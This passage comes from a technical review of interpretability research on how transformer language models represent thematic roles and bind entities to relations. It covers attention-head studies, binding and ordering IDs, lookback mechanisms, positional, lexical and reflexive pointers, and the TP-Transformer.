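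Several BERT heads did well. The best, head 5 in layer 11, reached an accuracy of 0.79 and stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 however many grammatical features separated the two sentences. In this head, the verb and the word for the thing given both attended more to the agent than to the patient. Attention from patient to agent was also stronger than attention in the other direction. These differences held across most of the 12 structures, whether the agent came first or last.

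In a human comparison, 70.3 per cent of participants rated the pair with matching roles as more similar when the structures differed in one or two features. The participants were judging general similarity, while the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples of this specific distinction, so the comparison does not show that the head tracks roles better than people do.

The result is the most direct evidence so far that attention weights follow thematic roles, but it comes only from BERT, a small model (110 million parameters) that lacks the causal mask used in today's text-generating models. For left-to-right models, the experiment tested only the hidden vectors, not the attention weights.

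The two tests were also unequal. Each of the 10 weights connects words that the researchers had already picked out, so an entry such as "verb to agent or patient" has the same meaning whether the sentence is about a man or a lawyer. The hidden-vector classifier had no such help. If the full stop holds A₁·tiger + A₂·panther, as in the slot scheme described earlier, subtracting the vector for the reversed sentence leaves

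(A₁ − A₂)(tiger − panther)

This difference points in another direction for lawyers and authors. Even if the slots were perfectly consistent, a linear classifier would struggle to find one direction that means "the roles are opposite" for every pair of nouns. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that roles may be present in a form their linear classifiers cannot detect.

### Hidden vectors that carry roles

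Other studies have found role information in hidden vectors, mostly by examining the vectors for the words involved instead of one vector for the sentence. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced edge probing, a test in which a classifier receives only the vectors for a predicate, such as "eat", and one of its arguments, such as "strawberry ice cream", and must name the role that connects them. Since the classifier cannot see the rest of the sentence, any information about context must already be in those vectors. Denning and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models represent thematic roles, but they point out that such tests usually rely on natural text, where the roles can often be guessed from plausibility.

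Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, dealt with that problem by using sentences whose words suggest the wrong grammatical roles, such as "The onion chopped the chef". They trained probes to recover grammatical role from BERT and GPT-2. In early layers, the vectors mostly reflected each word's usual role, so "chef" looked like a subject wherever it appeared. In later layers, the vectors of nouns in these unusual positions depended crucially on word order. This is evidence that vectors at individual token positions carry structural information, although it concerns subjects and objects, not agents and patients.

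Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small left-to-right transformers, with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then tested the models with questions about roles. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark "the dog" as the answer.

To find out how much of this ability came from ordinary word prediction, they froze the transformer layers and trained only the token embeddings and a linear output. As a baseline, they did the same with a transformer whose layers had random weights. They also trained the full model on the task. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

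| Transformer parameters | Random layers | Frozen pre-trained layers | Fully trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pre-training therefore added 12 to 19 points. The trainable embeddings cannot determine who did what to whom by themselves, because an embedding table gives the same vectors for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". In a stricter version, the researchers trained only the output and the embedding of the marker between question and sentence. Pre-training still made a significant difference in the two largest models.

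This fits with attention identifying much of who did what. The question comes first, so when the model reaches "dog", its attention heads can already draw on "Who took a walk?". The probe may therefore detect that a word answers the question, and the model might have no general marker for agents. A model that retrieves roles only when asked could get the same scores. The sentences are also natural, so word meaning alone could suggest the answer, since a dog is far more likely than a park to take a walk.

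Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons in the MLP layers that respond selectively to agents. They set the weights of these neurons to zero, trained the model on the task, and measured its F1 on questions about agents. F1 fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model and 1.9 in the next, but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 in the two larger ones. They suggest that larger models spread the role over more neurons, some of which interfere with each other. The evidence is weak, because each figure comes from a single training run and the scores were low throughout (the largest model's rose from 9.6 to 24.0). But zeroing the neurons also hurt smaller models and helped larger ones in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of models, over five runs each.

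These findings are compatible with those of Denning and colleagues. A vector at a noun can contain role information that hardly affects the vector at the full stop, and a probe trained on natural text can score well on such text but fail on reversible sentences. The fairest comparison would test edge probing and attention weights on the same reversible sentences in the same left-to-right model, but none of these studies did this.

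### Is attention an explanation?

Even a head that reliably attends to agents might not contribute to the model's answers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began a dispute over this. It studied an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, then combines the resulting vectors with a single attention layer. Many researchers treated the words that received the most attention as the reason for the network's output.

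Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the output. The agreement was weak. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also showed that quite different attention weights could give the same output. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, especially "was", the predicted probability that the review was negative stayed the same.

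A likely reason is that the vectors had already mixed before the network applied attention. The vector at "was" reflects the surrounding words, so it can supply much of the information that the vector at "waste" would have. The correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that keeps each word's vector separate until the attention layer. Transformers also mix their vectors, starting in the first layer, so a head in layer 11 that attends to "tiger" may be collecting information that came from "punched".

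Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the network's own attention weights may still have contributed to its output, even if other weights could have produced the same one. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, whereas the network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation among several. They also pointed out that a film review averages 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same output.

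"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's output. The simplest was to replace the learned weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two news-classification tasks, with scores of 0.960 and 0.964 on one of them, so those tasks cannot show whether attention explains anything. Another test used a trained network's weights in a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the simple model scored 0.753 with the trained network's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal ones. Whole networks could also be trained to reach the same outputs with different attention, but the resulting weights were usually much less useful to the simple model. On film reviews it scored 0.700 with these weights and 0.905 with the originals, although on a task about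 anaemia it did equally well with either set.

Who punched whom is a better test case than the tone of a film review, because a head with equal weights gives the same output when the two people are swapped, unless the vectors already record word order. So unequal attention weights must matter somewhere in the model, though not necessarily in the head a researcher studies.

A model can also behave differently when its attention weights are similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when a model is told not to use a certain word. In the cases with the most failures, the forbidden word received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.6 per cent either way. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in one or two heads. Still, the paper treats attention weights as a sign of where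 information can flow, and warns against using them to measure what the model uses.

Clark and colleagues wanted only to know what a model has learned, and considered a head that tracks direct objects an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it. This is a reasonable defence of their study, but the routing claim is about how the model gets its answer, so it also needs evidence that the model uses such heads.

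### Attention sinks

Many heads send most of their attention to a token that gives them almost no information, now called an attention sink. In BERT, the main sink is the separator token that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that it received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

Heads seem to attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply to a word. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured how much BERT's output would change with a small change in each attention weight. For attention to the separator, this effect became very small from layer 5 on, where that attention became large. Clark and colleagues had first considered that the separator might collect a summary of the passage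 for other heads to read. But in the heads that attended heavily to separators, the separators gave more than 90 per cent of their attention to themselves and each other, so they gathered little from the text.

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows that in a simplified model where only one token in each input matters, heads that do not focus on that token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A variant called softmax-1 reduces this problem by adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a head give little weight to every token.

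Sinks complicate the accuracy figures for dependency heads. All three 2019 studies excluded some or all of the special tokens when finding the word with the most attention. A head could therefore give 95 per cent of its attention to the separator, 3 per cent to the verb and 2 per cent to everything else, and still count as having found the verb. Clark and colleagues say that including the special tokens made little difference for most heads. Comparisons between agents and patients need the same caution. If a verb gives 2 per cent of its attention to the agent and 1 per cent to the patient, the difference can be perfectly consistent and still have little effect.

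The weights also don't show what the OV circuit does with each source. How much a source adds depends on the length of the vector the circuit turns it into as well as on its weight, so a source with a large weight adds almost nothing if its vector is very short, and one with a small weight may add a lot if its vector is long.

### What the agent head could be doing

If head 5 in layer 11 can distinguish agents from patients, the vectors it reads must together already contain the information it needs. So Denning and colleagues' results cannot mean that BERT represents roles only in its attention and not in its hidden vectors. Their main test of the hidden vectors used the opening token, while the head uses the vectors at the nouns and the verb.

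The correlation also doesn't show whether the model uses the head. Boleda (2025) writes in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that probing can show that a model encodes syntax but not how it does so. Other heads may do the same job, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites later work in which a head's effect depends on context and on other heads. Testing whether the model uses a head requires interventions, which researchers have carried out on several grammatical circuits.

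In this head, the verb, the thing given and the patient all attend more to the agent. The simplest explanation is that BERT has already marked the agent's position with a feature, and the head attends to any position with that feature. The role would then be a direction at a single position, as in the feature view, and the attention pattern would follow from it. The other possibility is that the verb and its agent share a code, as in the middle version of the routing claim, and the head picks out the agent by matching their codes.

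All 1,200 of Denning and colleagues' sentences describe a single act of giving, and sentences with one event cannot distinguish between these explanations. A sentence with two events could, such as "The tiger that the lion chased punched the panther." The tiger and the lion are both agents, and the tiger is also a patient. If the head follows a general mark for agents, "punched" should attend to both the tiger and the lion. If it matches codes, "punched" should attend to the tiger and "chased" to the lion.

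## How do models link two items in a text and retrieve the link?

In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", both people have the same role, so a model that recorded only the role of each word could not answer "Who loves pie?" It also has to represent that Ann goes with pie and Pete with jam, which is called binding. Since 2023, researchers have studied binding mainly by intervening on left-to-right models. These experiments provide evidence about what a model uses to reach its answer, which attention weights alone could not establish.

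### From the question to the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, traced how models answer questions of this kind. "Ann" comes before "pie" in the text, and for answers that come first their evidence supports roughly these steps:

1. At "Ann", the model forms a pointer to Ann, a code that attention heads can later use to find this position again.
2. At "pie", an attention head copies the pointer from "Ann". The vector at "pie" now holds information about both members of the pair. The vector at "Ann" cannot, because of the causal mask.
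3. When the model reaches "pie" in the question, attention finds the earlier "pie" and copies the pointer from it.
4. The last position copies the pointer from the question's "pie".
5. In a later layer, a head at the last position turns the pointer into a query. The key at "Ann" matches it, so the head attends there and copies the name, and the model predicts "Ann".

For several layers, then, the last position holds a way to find the answer without holding the answer.

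The question "What does Ann love?" needs fewer steps. Because "pie" comes after "Ann" in the text, the vector at "pie" can already include a record of Ann. The last position takes "Ann" from the question, finds the position with the matching record, and copies "pie".

Models also have another way to find the answer, which relies on the order of the pairs. Researchers found that one first.

### Binding IDs

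In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA 30B short texts in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked it to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model attaches the same abstract label, called a binding ID, to each person and that person's country. To answer a question about Bob, the model would then retrieve the country whose label matches his.

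In their account, the label is a vector that the model adds to the content:

vector at person k = f(person) + b(k)

vector at country k = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The codes b and c can be different vectors as long as the model can match b(1) with c(1). To isolate the codes, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over many texts. The parts that encode the countries cancel out, leaving c(1) − c(0). Adding this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" swaps the two codes without changing the countries.

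This is the test needed to evaluate the middle version of the routing claim. The table gives the model's accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it follows the original text.

| Codes swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the codes of only the people or only the countries made the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, so the model pairs a person with the country whose code matches. Using random vectors instead of the differences had almost no effect on the answers.

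The codes are not just token positions. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position embeddings so that attention was computed as if the two people had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and codes taken from one task also worked in others. But on one question-answering task, the models used a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

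### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) report in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the codes mostly represent the order in which things appear. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as one beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Each list ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at the box's letter in that last sentence from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the middle layers, the vectors' positions along one direction followed the order of the boxes in the list, whatever their letters. They call the value along this direction an ordering ID.

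They then pushed the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one example the list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map". The next four steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat". The model skipped "coat" because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

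A box's order in the list usually rises with its token position, so Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler text of varying length before the list. Filler moves every box to a later token position but doesn't change their order. The ordering ID correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This probably explains why changing the position embeddings made little difference to Feng and Steinhardt's model, which had already encoded the order in the vectors.

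In another control, which matters more for relations, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that each object and box still appeared together but the object was no longer described as being in the box. The ordering IDs of the object and the box still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. The ordering ID therefore mainly represents that two things appeared at the same point in the list, and carries little information about how they are related. If the model gives "tiger" and "panther" the same ordering ID because they belong to the first event, that ID will be the same whichever of them threw the punch.

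### Lookbacks

Both studies showed that models use these codes, but neither followed one from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) did so with stories about two characters who each fill an opaque container with a drink. In one story, Bob fills the first container with beer and Carla fills the second with coffee. The model has to report what a character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character could not have seen its contents. Most of the published results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

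Prakash and colleagues call the recurring pattern they found a lookback. Attention copies a reference, such as Carla's ordering ID, to two positions. One copy, the address, goes to the position that holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position where the model needs the payload. The query comes from the pointer and the key from the address, so a head attends from the pointer's position to the address's position and copies the payload. The two copies need not be identical, as long as the QK circuit gives the pair a high score.

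Answering a question about a belief takes two lookbacks in a row:

| | Address, at the drink | Pointer, at the last position | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | ordering IDs of the character and the container | the same two IDs, taken from the question | ordering ID of the drink |
| Answer lookback | ordering ID of the drink | the ID that the binding lookback retrieved | the drink itself |

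Prakash and colleagues found evidence for the pointer by copying a vector from the model's run on one story into its run on another. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer to a question about it is "coffee". The second story has the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers patched the vector at the last position from the second story into the run on the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model output "tea", so the patch had copied a finished answer. Between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

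They located the other parts in a similar way. Ordering IDs for the characters and containers had an effect at those words in layers 20 to 34, and at the drinks in layers 33 to 38. To get the first result, they had to hold the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the changed reference would spread to both the address and the pointer, which would still match, leaving the answer unchanged. In Feng and Steinhardt's table, swapping both sets of codes likewise undid the effect of swapping one.

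A lookback resembles the induction heads described earlier, but Prakash and colleagues point out that it copies the same information both to where the payload is stored and to where it will be needed. They suggest that models learn to do this because a model processes each part of a text without access to what follows. It cannot compute the answer to every possible question in advance, but it can store information with an address for later retrieval.

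Stories with an extra sentence about who can see whom provide some of the best evidence that a link can depend on two positions at once. In these stories, if Bob can observe Carla, he also knows what is in her container. Prakash and colleagues copied vectors from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which the character could not. In layers 10 to 23, copying only the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. After layer 31, copying only the vectors of the question and answer had the same effect. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both sets changed the answer. Their explanation is that the address and the pointer had already separated, so changing only one left the two mismatched.

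Each of the main experiments used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures. Prakash and colleagues also report results for the models Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and for BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs.

### Three pointers in one vector

With only two drinks, a pointer that means "the first one" or "the second one" is enough. In longer lists it becomes unreliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three items, and concluded that the last position carries up to three pointers at once:

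- The **positional** pointer is the number of the group, such as "second group".
- The **lexical** pointer is the item named in the question. For "What does Ann love?", it is "Ann", and the model looks for the item bound to her.
- The **reflexive** pointer refers to the answer itself. It starts at the answer's position and leads back there, as in the steps for "Who loves pie?" above.

When a model answers a question normally, all three lead to the same word, so nobody can tell them apart from the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts that make the pointers disagree:

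| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They then took the vector at the last position of the second text and patched it into the run on the original text. If the vector carries "second group", the model will look up the second group in the original text and answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the model will find Ann in the original text and answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to pie, the model will answer "pie". If the vector makes no difference, the model will still answer "tea".

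"Pie" is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the second text, so the vector might already contain that answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the second text's answer with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. The model should then answer "cod" only if the vector contains the answer itself, because a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to retrieve. When they copied the vector from the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", but when they copied it from the next layer, it did. Blocking attention from the last position to the answer gave the same contrast, so the vector contained a pointer before retrieval.

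The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did at least two of the tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. The tasks ranged from musicians at a festival to entries in a Python dictionary.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone when it referred to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Many other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the pointer gave only an approximate position. A probe trained on the model's vectors was also worse at distinguishing the middle groups, and it got worse as the number of groups grew. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group lists, the results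 still depended mostly on the number of groups rather than on length.

In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the other two pointers. It used mostly the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its group, mostly the lexical pointer when the answer came last, and both when the answer was between two other items. This follows from the causal mask, as with the two questions about Ann and pie above.

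### How well do the three pointers predict the answer?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this account into a formula for the score of each possible answer. If the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to groups P, L and R, the candidate in group i gets

Yᵢ = w · N(i; P, σ²) + a(L) · [i = L] + b(R) · [i = R]

A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve centred on group P, so the positional pointer also raises the scores of nearby groups. The curve's width σ depends on P. The lexical and reflexive pointers each add to the score of a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's position in the list.

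They fitted the weights to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's averaged predictions on the festival task, with 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. They then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations. The scores measure how similar the two distributions are, from 0 to 1.

| What the formula includes | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
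|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| An exact positional pointer only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 95 per cent agreement is the average of the first row. It measures how closely the formula's probabilities match the model's, not how often the formula predicts the right word, and a formula that treats every group alike averages 0.50. In the other rows, an exact positional pointer alone, which is how earlier work described retrieval, did slightly worse than treating all groups alike, because it puts all its probability on one group and the model's answer often comes from another. Removing the lexical pointer made little difference when the answer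 came first in its group, and removing the reflexive pointer made little difference when it came last. Results were similar for a second task and for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The pointers also affect each other in ways the formula leaves out. When the lexical pointer led to a group near the positional pointer's group, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. The lexical effect weakened when its group was near the reflexive pointer's group.

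Real texts do not usually consist of 20 groups in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups. The pattern held when the filler made the texts about ten times longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical pointer was weaker, and the positional pointer carried almost no information about the first half of the list apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

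### The route that the pointer takes

Patching shows where a pointer is but not how it got there. To study how it got there, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used attention knockout on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, giving it lists of objects in boxes and questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?". Without knockout, the model answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly.

They first stopped the last position from attending to "medicine" in the question. Blocking this connection in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy to 37 per cent. Some of the information apparently travelled through the next token, "in", because accuracy fell to 8 per cent when they also stopped the last position from attending there. Blocking attention to "in" alone lowered accuracy by only one point. When they let the last position attend to "in" but stopped both from attending to "medicine", accuracy was 6 per cent.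 So the pointer reaches the last position from the item in the question, either directly or through the next token.

Where that item gets the pointer depends on the question. When the objects come first in the text, the answer to "What is in Box Q?" is the earlier member of a pair, and finding it requires the reflexive pointer. Stopping "Q" in the question from attending to the earlier "Q" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 per cent, while blocking attention to the other members of the same group had no effect. The first block was most effective in layers 8 to 12, and the connection it removes is step 3 of the account of "Who loves pie?".

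The answer to "Which box is the ball in?" is the later member of the pair, so the lexical pointer is enough. When the researchers stopped "ball" in the question from attending to any item in the list, in every layer, accuracy was still 90 per cent, so the word "ball" can serve as the pointer without information from the list.

These knockouts are the most direct evidence in this line of work that particular connections between positions matter, though they come from one small model. When a knockout has little effect, the usual worry is that other heads made up for the blocked connection. The drop from 98 to 6 per cent is too large for that to have happened here.

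### A grid of entities and relations

Each group in these lists has one relation, such as loving or being in a box, but a longer text may say several things about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) tested this case with short stories about three people or objects that each have four relations. In one story, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Jose is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation, so Berlin has the index pair [2, 2].

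They had a language model write 1,000 stories in each of five domains, including cities, jobs and family members. They then took the vectors at words such as "Berlin" from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and applied partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in a set of vectors that best predict a set of numbers. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. When they plotted the vectors along the best two directions, the points formed a rough grid, with people along one axis, relations along the other, and each of the 12 index pairs in its own cell.

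To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it analogy questions such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", because a direct question such as "Where does Jose live?" would have let it match the wording of the story. They moved the vector at "Berlin" towards 10,000 points spread over the plane and recorded how strongly the model predicted "Berlin" each time. The score was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell towards the neighbouring ones. In some domains, some cells were missing from the plots, which they attribute to reducing the grid to two dimensions.

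Changing the indices in the question also changed the answer. When the researchers shifted the relation index at "Perm" by one, the original answer became less likely and the city for Jose's next relation became more likely. Shifting the person index at "Jose", or either index at the last position, had the same kind of effect. Large changes along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while changes in random directions had little effect. The researchers also ranked attention heads by how much index information each one brought to the last position. Disabling the top-ranked heads, a small group in the middle layers, reduced accuracy far more than disabling random heads.

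To test whether the grid just reflects word order, Dai and colleagues shuffled the cities of the second and third person but kept each relation's original index. Directions learned from the shuffled stories predicted the indices in the original ones with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse also worked. The relation index therefore stays with the relation even when its place in the sentence changes.

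The grid also reflects meaning to some extent. When two relations in a story about jobs were similar, such as hating one job and disliking another, the two jobs had similar vectors in the grid's subspace. This pattern was less clear in random directions. The relation index differs in this from the ordering IDs of 2024, which hardly changed when the relation disappeared from the text.

The evidence that the grid is general is weaker. Directions learned in one domain were often poor predictors of the indices in another. Predictions improved after the researchers added a vector for the average difference between the two domains. But they computed a separate vector for each index pair, so choosing the right one requires already knowing the indices. They acknowledge that the added vector may contain index information. On real documents, the method worked better the more a document resembled the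 training texts.

A further test shows that a model can hold the right link at one token position but fail to use it in its answer. The texts say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then add that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Dai and colleagues trained directions on other texts and used them to read the person index at "female" in a 13-billion-parameter model. This method identified the right person in 94 per cent of the texts that went against the stereotype. Asking the model directly gave the right answer in only about 56 per cent, a figure Dai and colleagues estimated from a chart in an earlier study.

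### Which version of the routing claim do the codes support?

For these tasks, the strong version looks wrong. Ordering IDs and grid cells are directions in the vectors at single positions, linear methods can read them, and changing them changes the answer predictably. Someone could still defend the strong version for thematic roles, since none of these directions stands for "agent", but they would have to explain why a model that encodes which items belong together would not also encode the role of each item.

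The middle version fits the ordering IDs well. Suppose a feature dictionary had an entry for "second person, second relation" and a researcher saw it active at "Berlin". To conclude that Berlin is Jose's home, the researcher would also have to find the second person, at another position, and work out what the second relation is. The model has to bring the same codes together, and it answers correctly only if they match.

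The lexical pointer is harder to classify. It works because the vector at "pie" includes a record of Ann in particular. If that record is an ordinary feature, a good dictionary could include a "goes with Ann" entry that is active at "pie", and a researcher could read the pair from one position. The pointer would then resemble the slots of the weak version, in which attention builds the link but the result is available at its destination. None of these studies broke the pointers down into dictionary features, so it is still unclear whether the record is such a feature or a code that only attention heads can use. For items in the middle of long lists, the model relies heavily on the lexical and reflexive pointers, so no single version describes everything it does.

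Most of these experiments also changed whole vectors or subspaces of them, so they give indirect evidence of the attention step, based on the layers and positions where the changes had an effect. Some later work tests for it more directly by looking for the codes inside the QK circuit.

There is a larger gap between these tasks and predicate-argument structure. In "Ann loves pie", the roles are clear from the words alone, because a pie can't love. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew the items for each role from separate sets, such as people and foods, so a model can identify the roles in the same way and only has to find the right pair. They varied the wording, but with phrases like "was left in" and "ended up in", which keep the object and the box in the same roles. Each group of items also ends before the next begins, whereas in "The tiger that the lion chased punched the panther" one event interrupts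 the other, and it is unclear which number each animal would get.

The stories about family and work by Dai and colleagues come closest to having reversible roles, since they use names on both sides of the relation. In one, Eric "was taught by Jack", and the names alone do not show who was the teacher. But in the published examples the person named first is always the pupil, and the experiments do not compare "was taught by Jack" with "taught Jack". Both versions would name Eric first and describe the same event, teaching. Jack will fall in the same cell in both if the relation index depends only on which event a name belongs to, and in different cells if it also represents roles.

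## Can attention between pairs of tokens express every relation?

An attention weight is one number for one ordered pair of positions. If a head at the full stop of "The tiger punched the panther." gives "tiger" a weight of 0.6, that number doesn't mark the tiger as the agent. A single weight also can't relate three participants, as "Ann gave Bob a book" requires. The missing information has to come from elsewhere in the architecture.

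### How a pair of positions gets a label

The head that copies a word can also label its role. Suppose tiger is (1, 0) and panther is (0, 1), and two heads write to the full stop, one copying the agent and the other the patient. Their OV matrices might write the agent to the first two coordinates and the patient to the last two. Or the matrices might be equal and write both words to the same two coordinates.

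| OV matrices | Tiger punches panther | Panther punches tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output coordinates | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Shared output coordinates | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The sum distinguishes the roles in the first row but not in the second. Both heads attend to the right nouns in all four cases, so a researcher who looked only at attention patterns could not tell whether the sum distinguished the roles.

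Real heads may well fall in between. If the patient head wrote to the same coordinates as the agent head but at half the strength, the sums for the two events would be (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). A later layer could still distinguish the events, but only by the sizes of the numbers, and it might process a tiger that was punched as if it were a faint trace of some other tiger.

The vector (1, 0, 0, 1) sits at a single position, and its first coordinate is a direction for "tiger as agent" that a feature dictionary could find. In heads like these, routing and features are successive stages of one computation, so the two accounts are not strictly opposed. Evidence that a head finds the agent therefore does little to support the strong version of the routing claim. Its defenders would also have to show that the head's output does not mark the role.

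### Does stacking attention layers blur the structure?

In *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) describe an attention layer as a graph. Token positions are the nodes, attention weights are the strengths of the edges, and each edge is labelled with the number of its attention head, so a layer with eight heads has only eight labels. They argue that this is too few for nested structures, and give the example of distinguishing (a/b)/(c/d) from (a/d)/(c/b).

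Take a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. In the first layer, "a" attends to "b" and "c" attends to "d", both through the same OV matrix V. The position of "a" then holds a + Vb, and the position of "c" holds c + Vd. In the next layer, some position attends equally to both and receives, apart from a matrix and a factor of one half,

a + c + Vb + Vd

For the other expression, the two positions hold a + Vd and c + Vb, which add up to the same vector, so the pairing of denominators with numerators is lost. If two punches are added into one vector, who punched whom is lost in the same way, even if agents and patients have distinct OV matrices.

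Schlag and colleagues concede that a standard transformer could resolve the ambiguity with other heads or with nonlinear maps between the attention layers, though they doubt that the separation would be clean. With a separate head for each fraction, the receiving position gets W₁(a + Vb) + W₂(c + Vd), and swapping b and d changes this sum. Alternatively, before a later head mixes the fractions, an MLP at "a" could add a feature that is active only when a and b occur together. The argument therefore applies to the simplified network, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained transformers have the problem.

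Schlag and colleagues' remedy, the TP-Transformer, builds a form of tensor-product binding into every head. The receiving position computes a role vector r, and the head multiplies what it has retrieved by r, entry by entry. Since "a" and "c" compute different role vectors, b and d are multiplied by different vectors before a later layer adds them up. They trained this model and an ordinary transformer for a million steps each on 56 kinds of mathematics problem, written character by character.

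| Model | Parameters, millions | Correct within the training range, % | Correct beyond it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 | 79.54 | 53.28 |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 | 81.92 | 54.67 |
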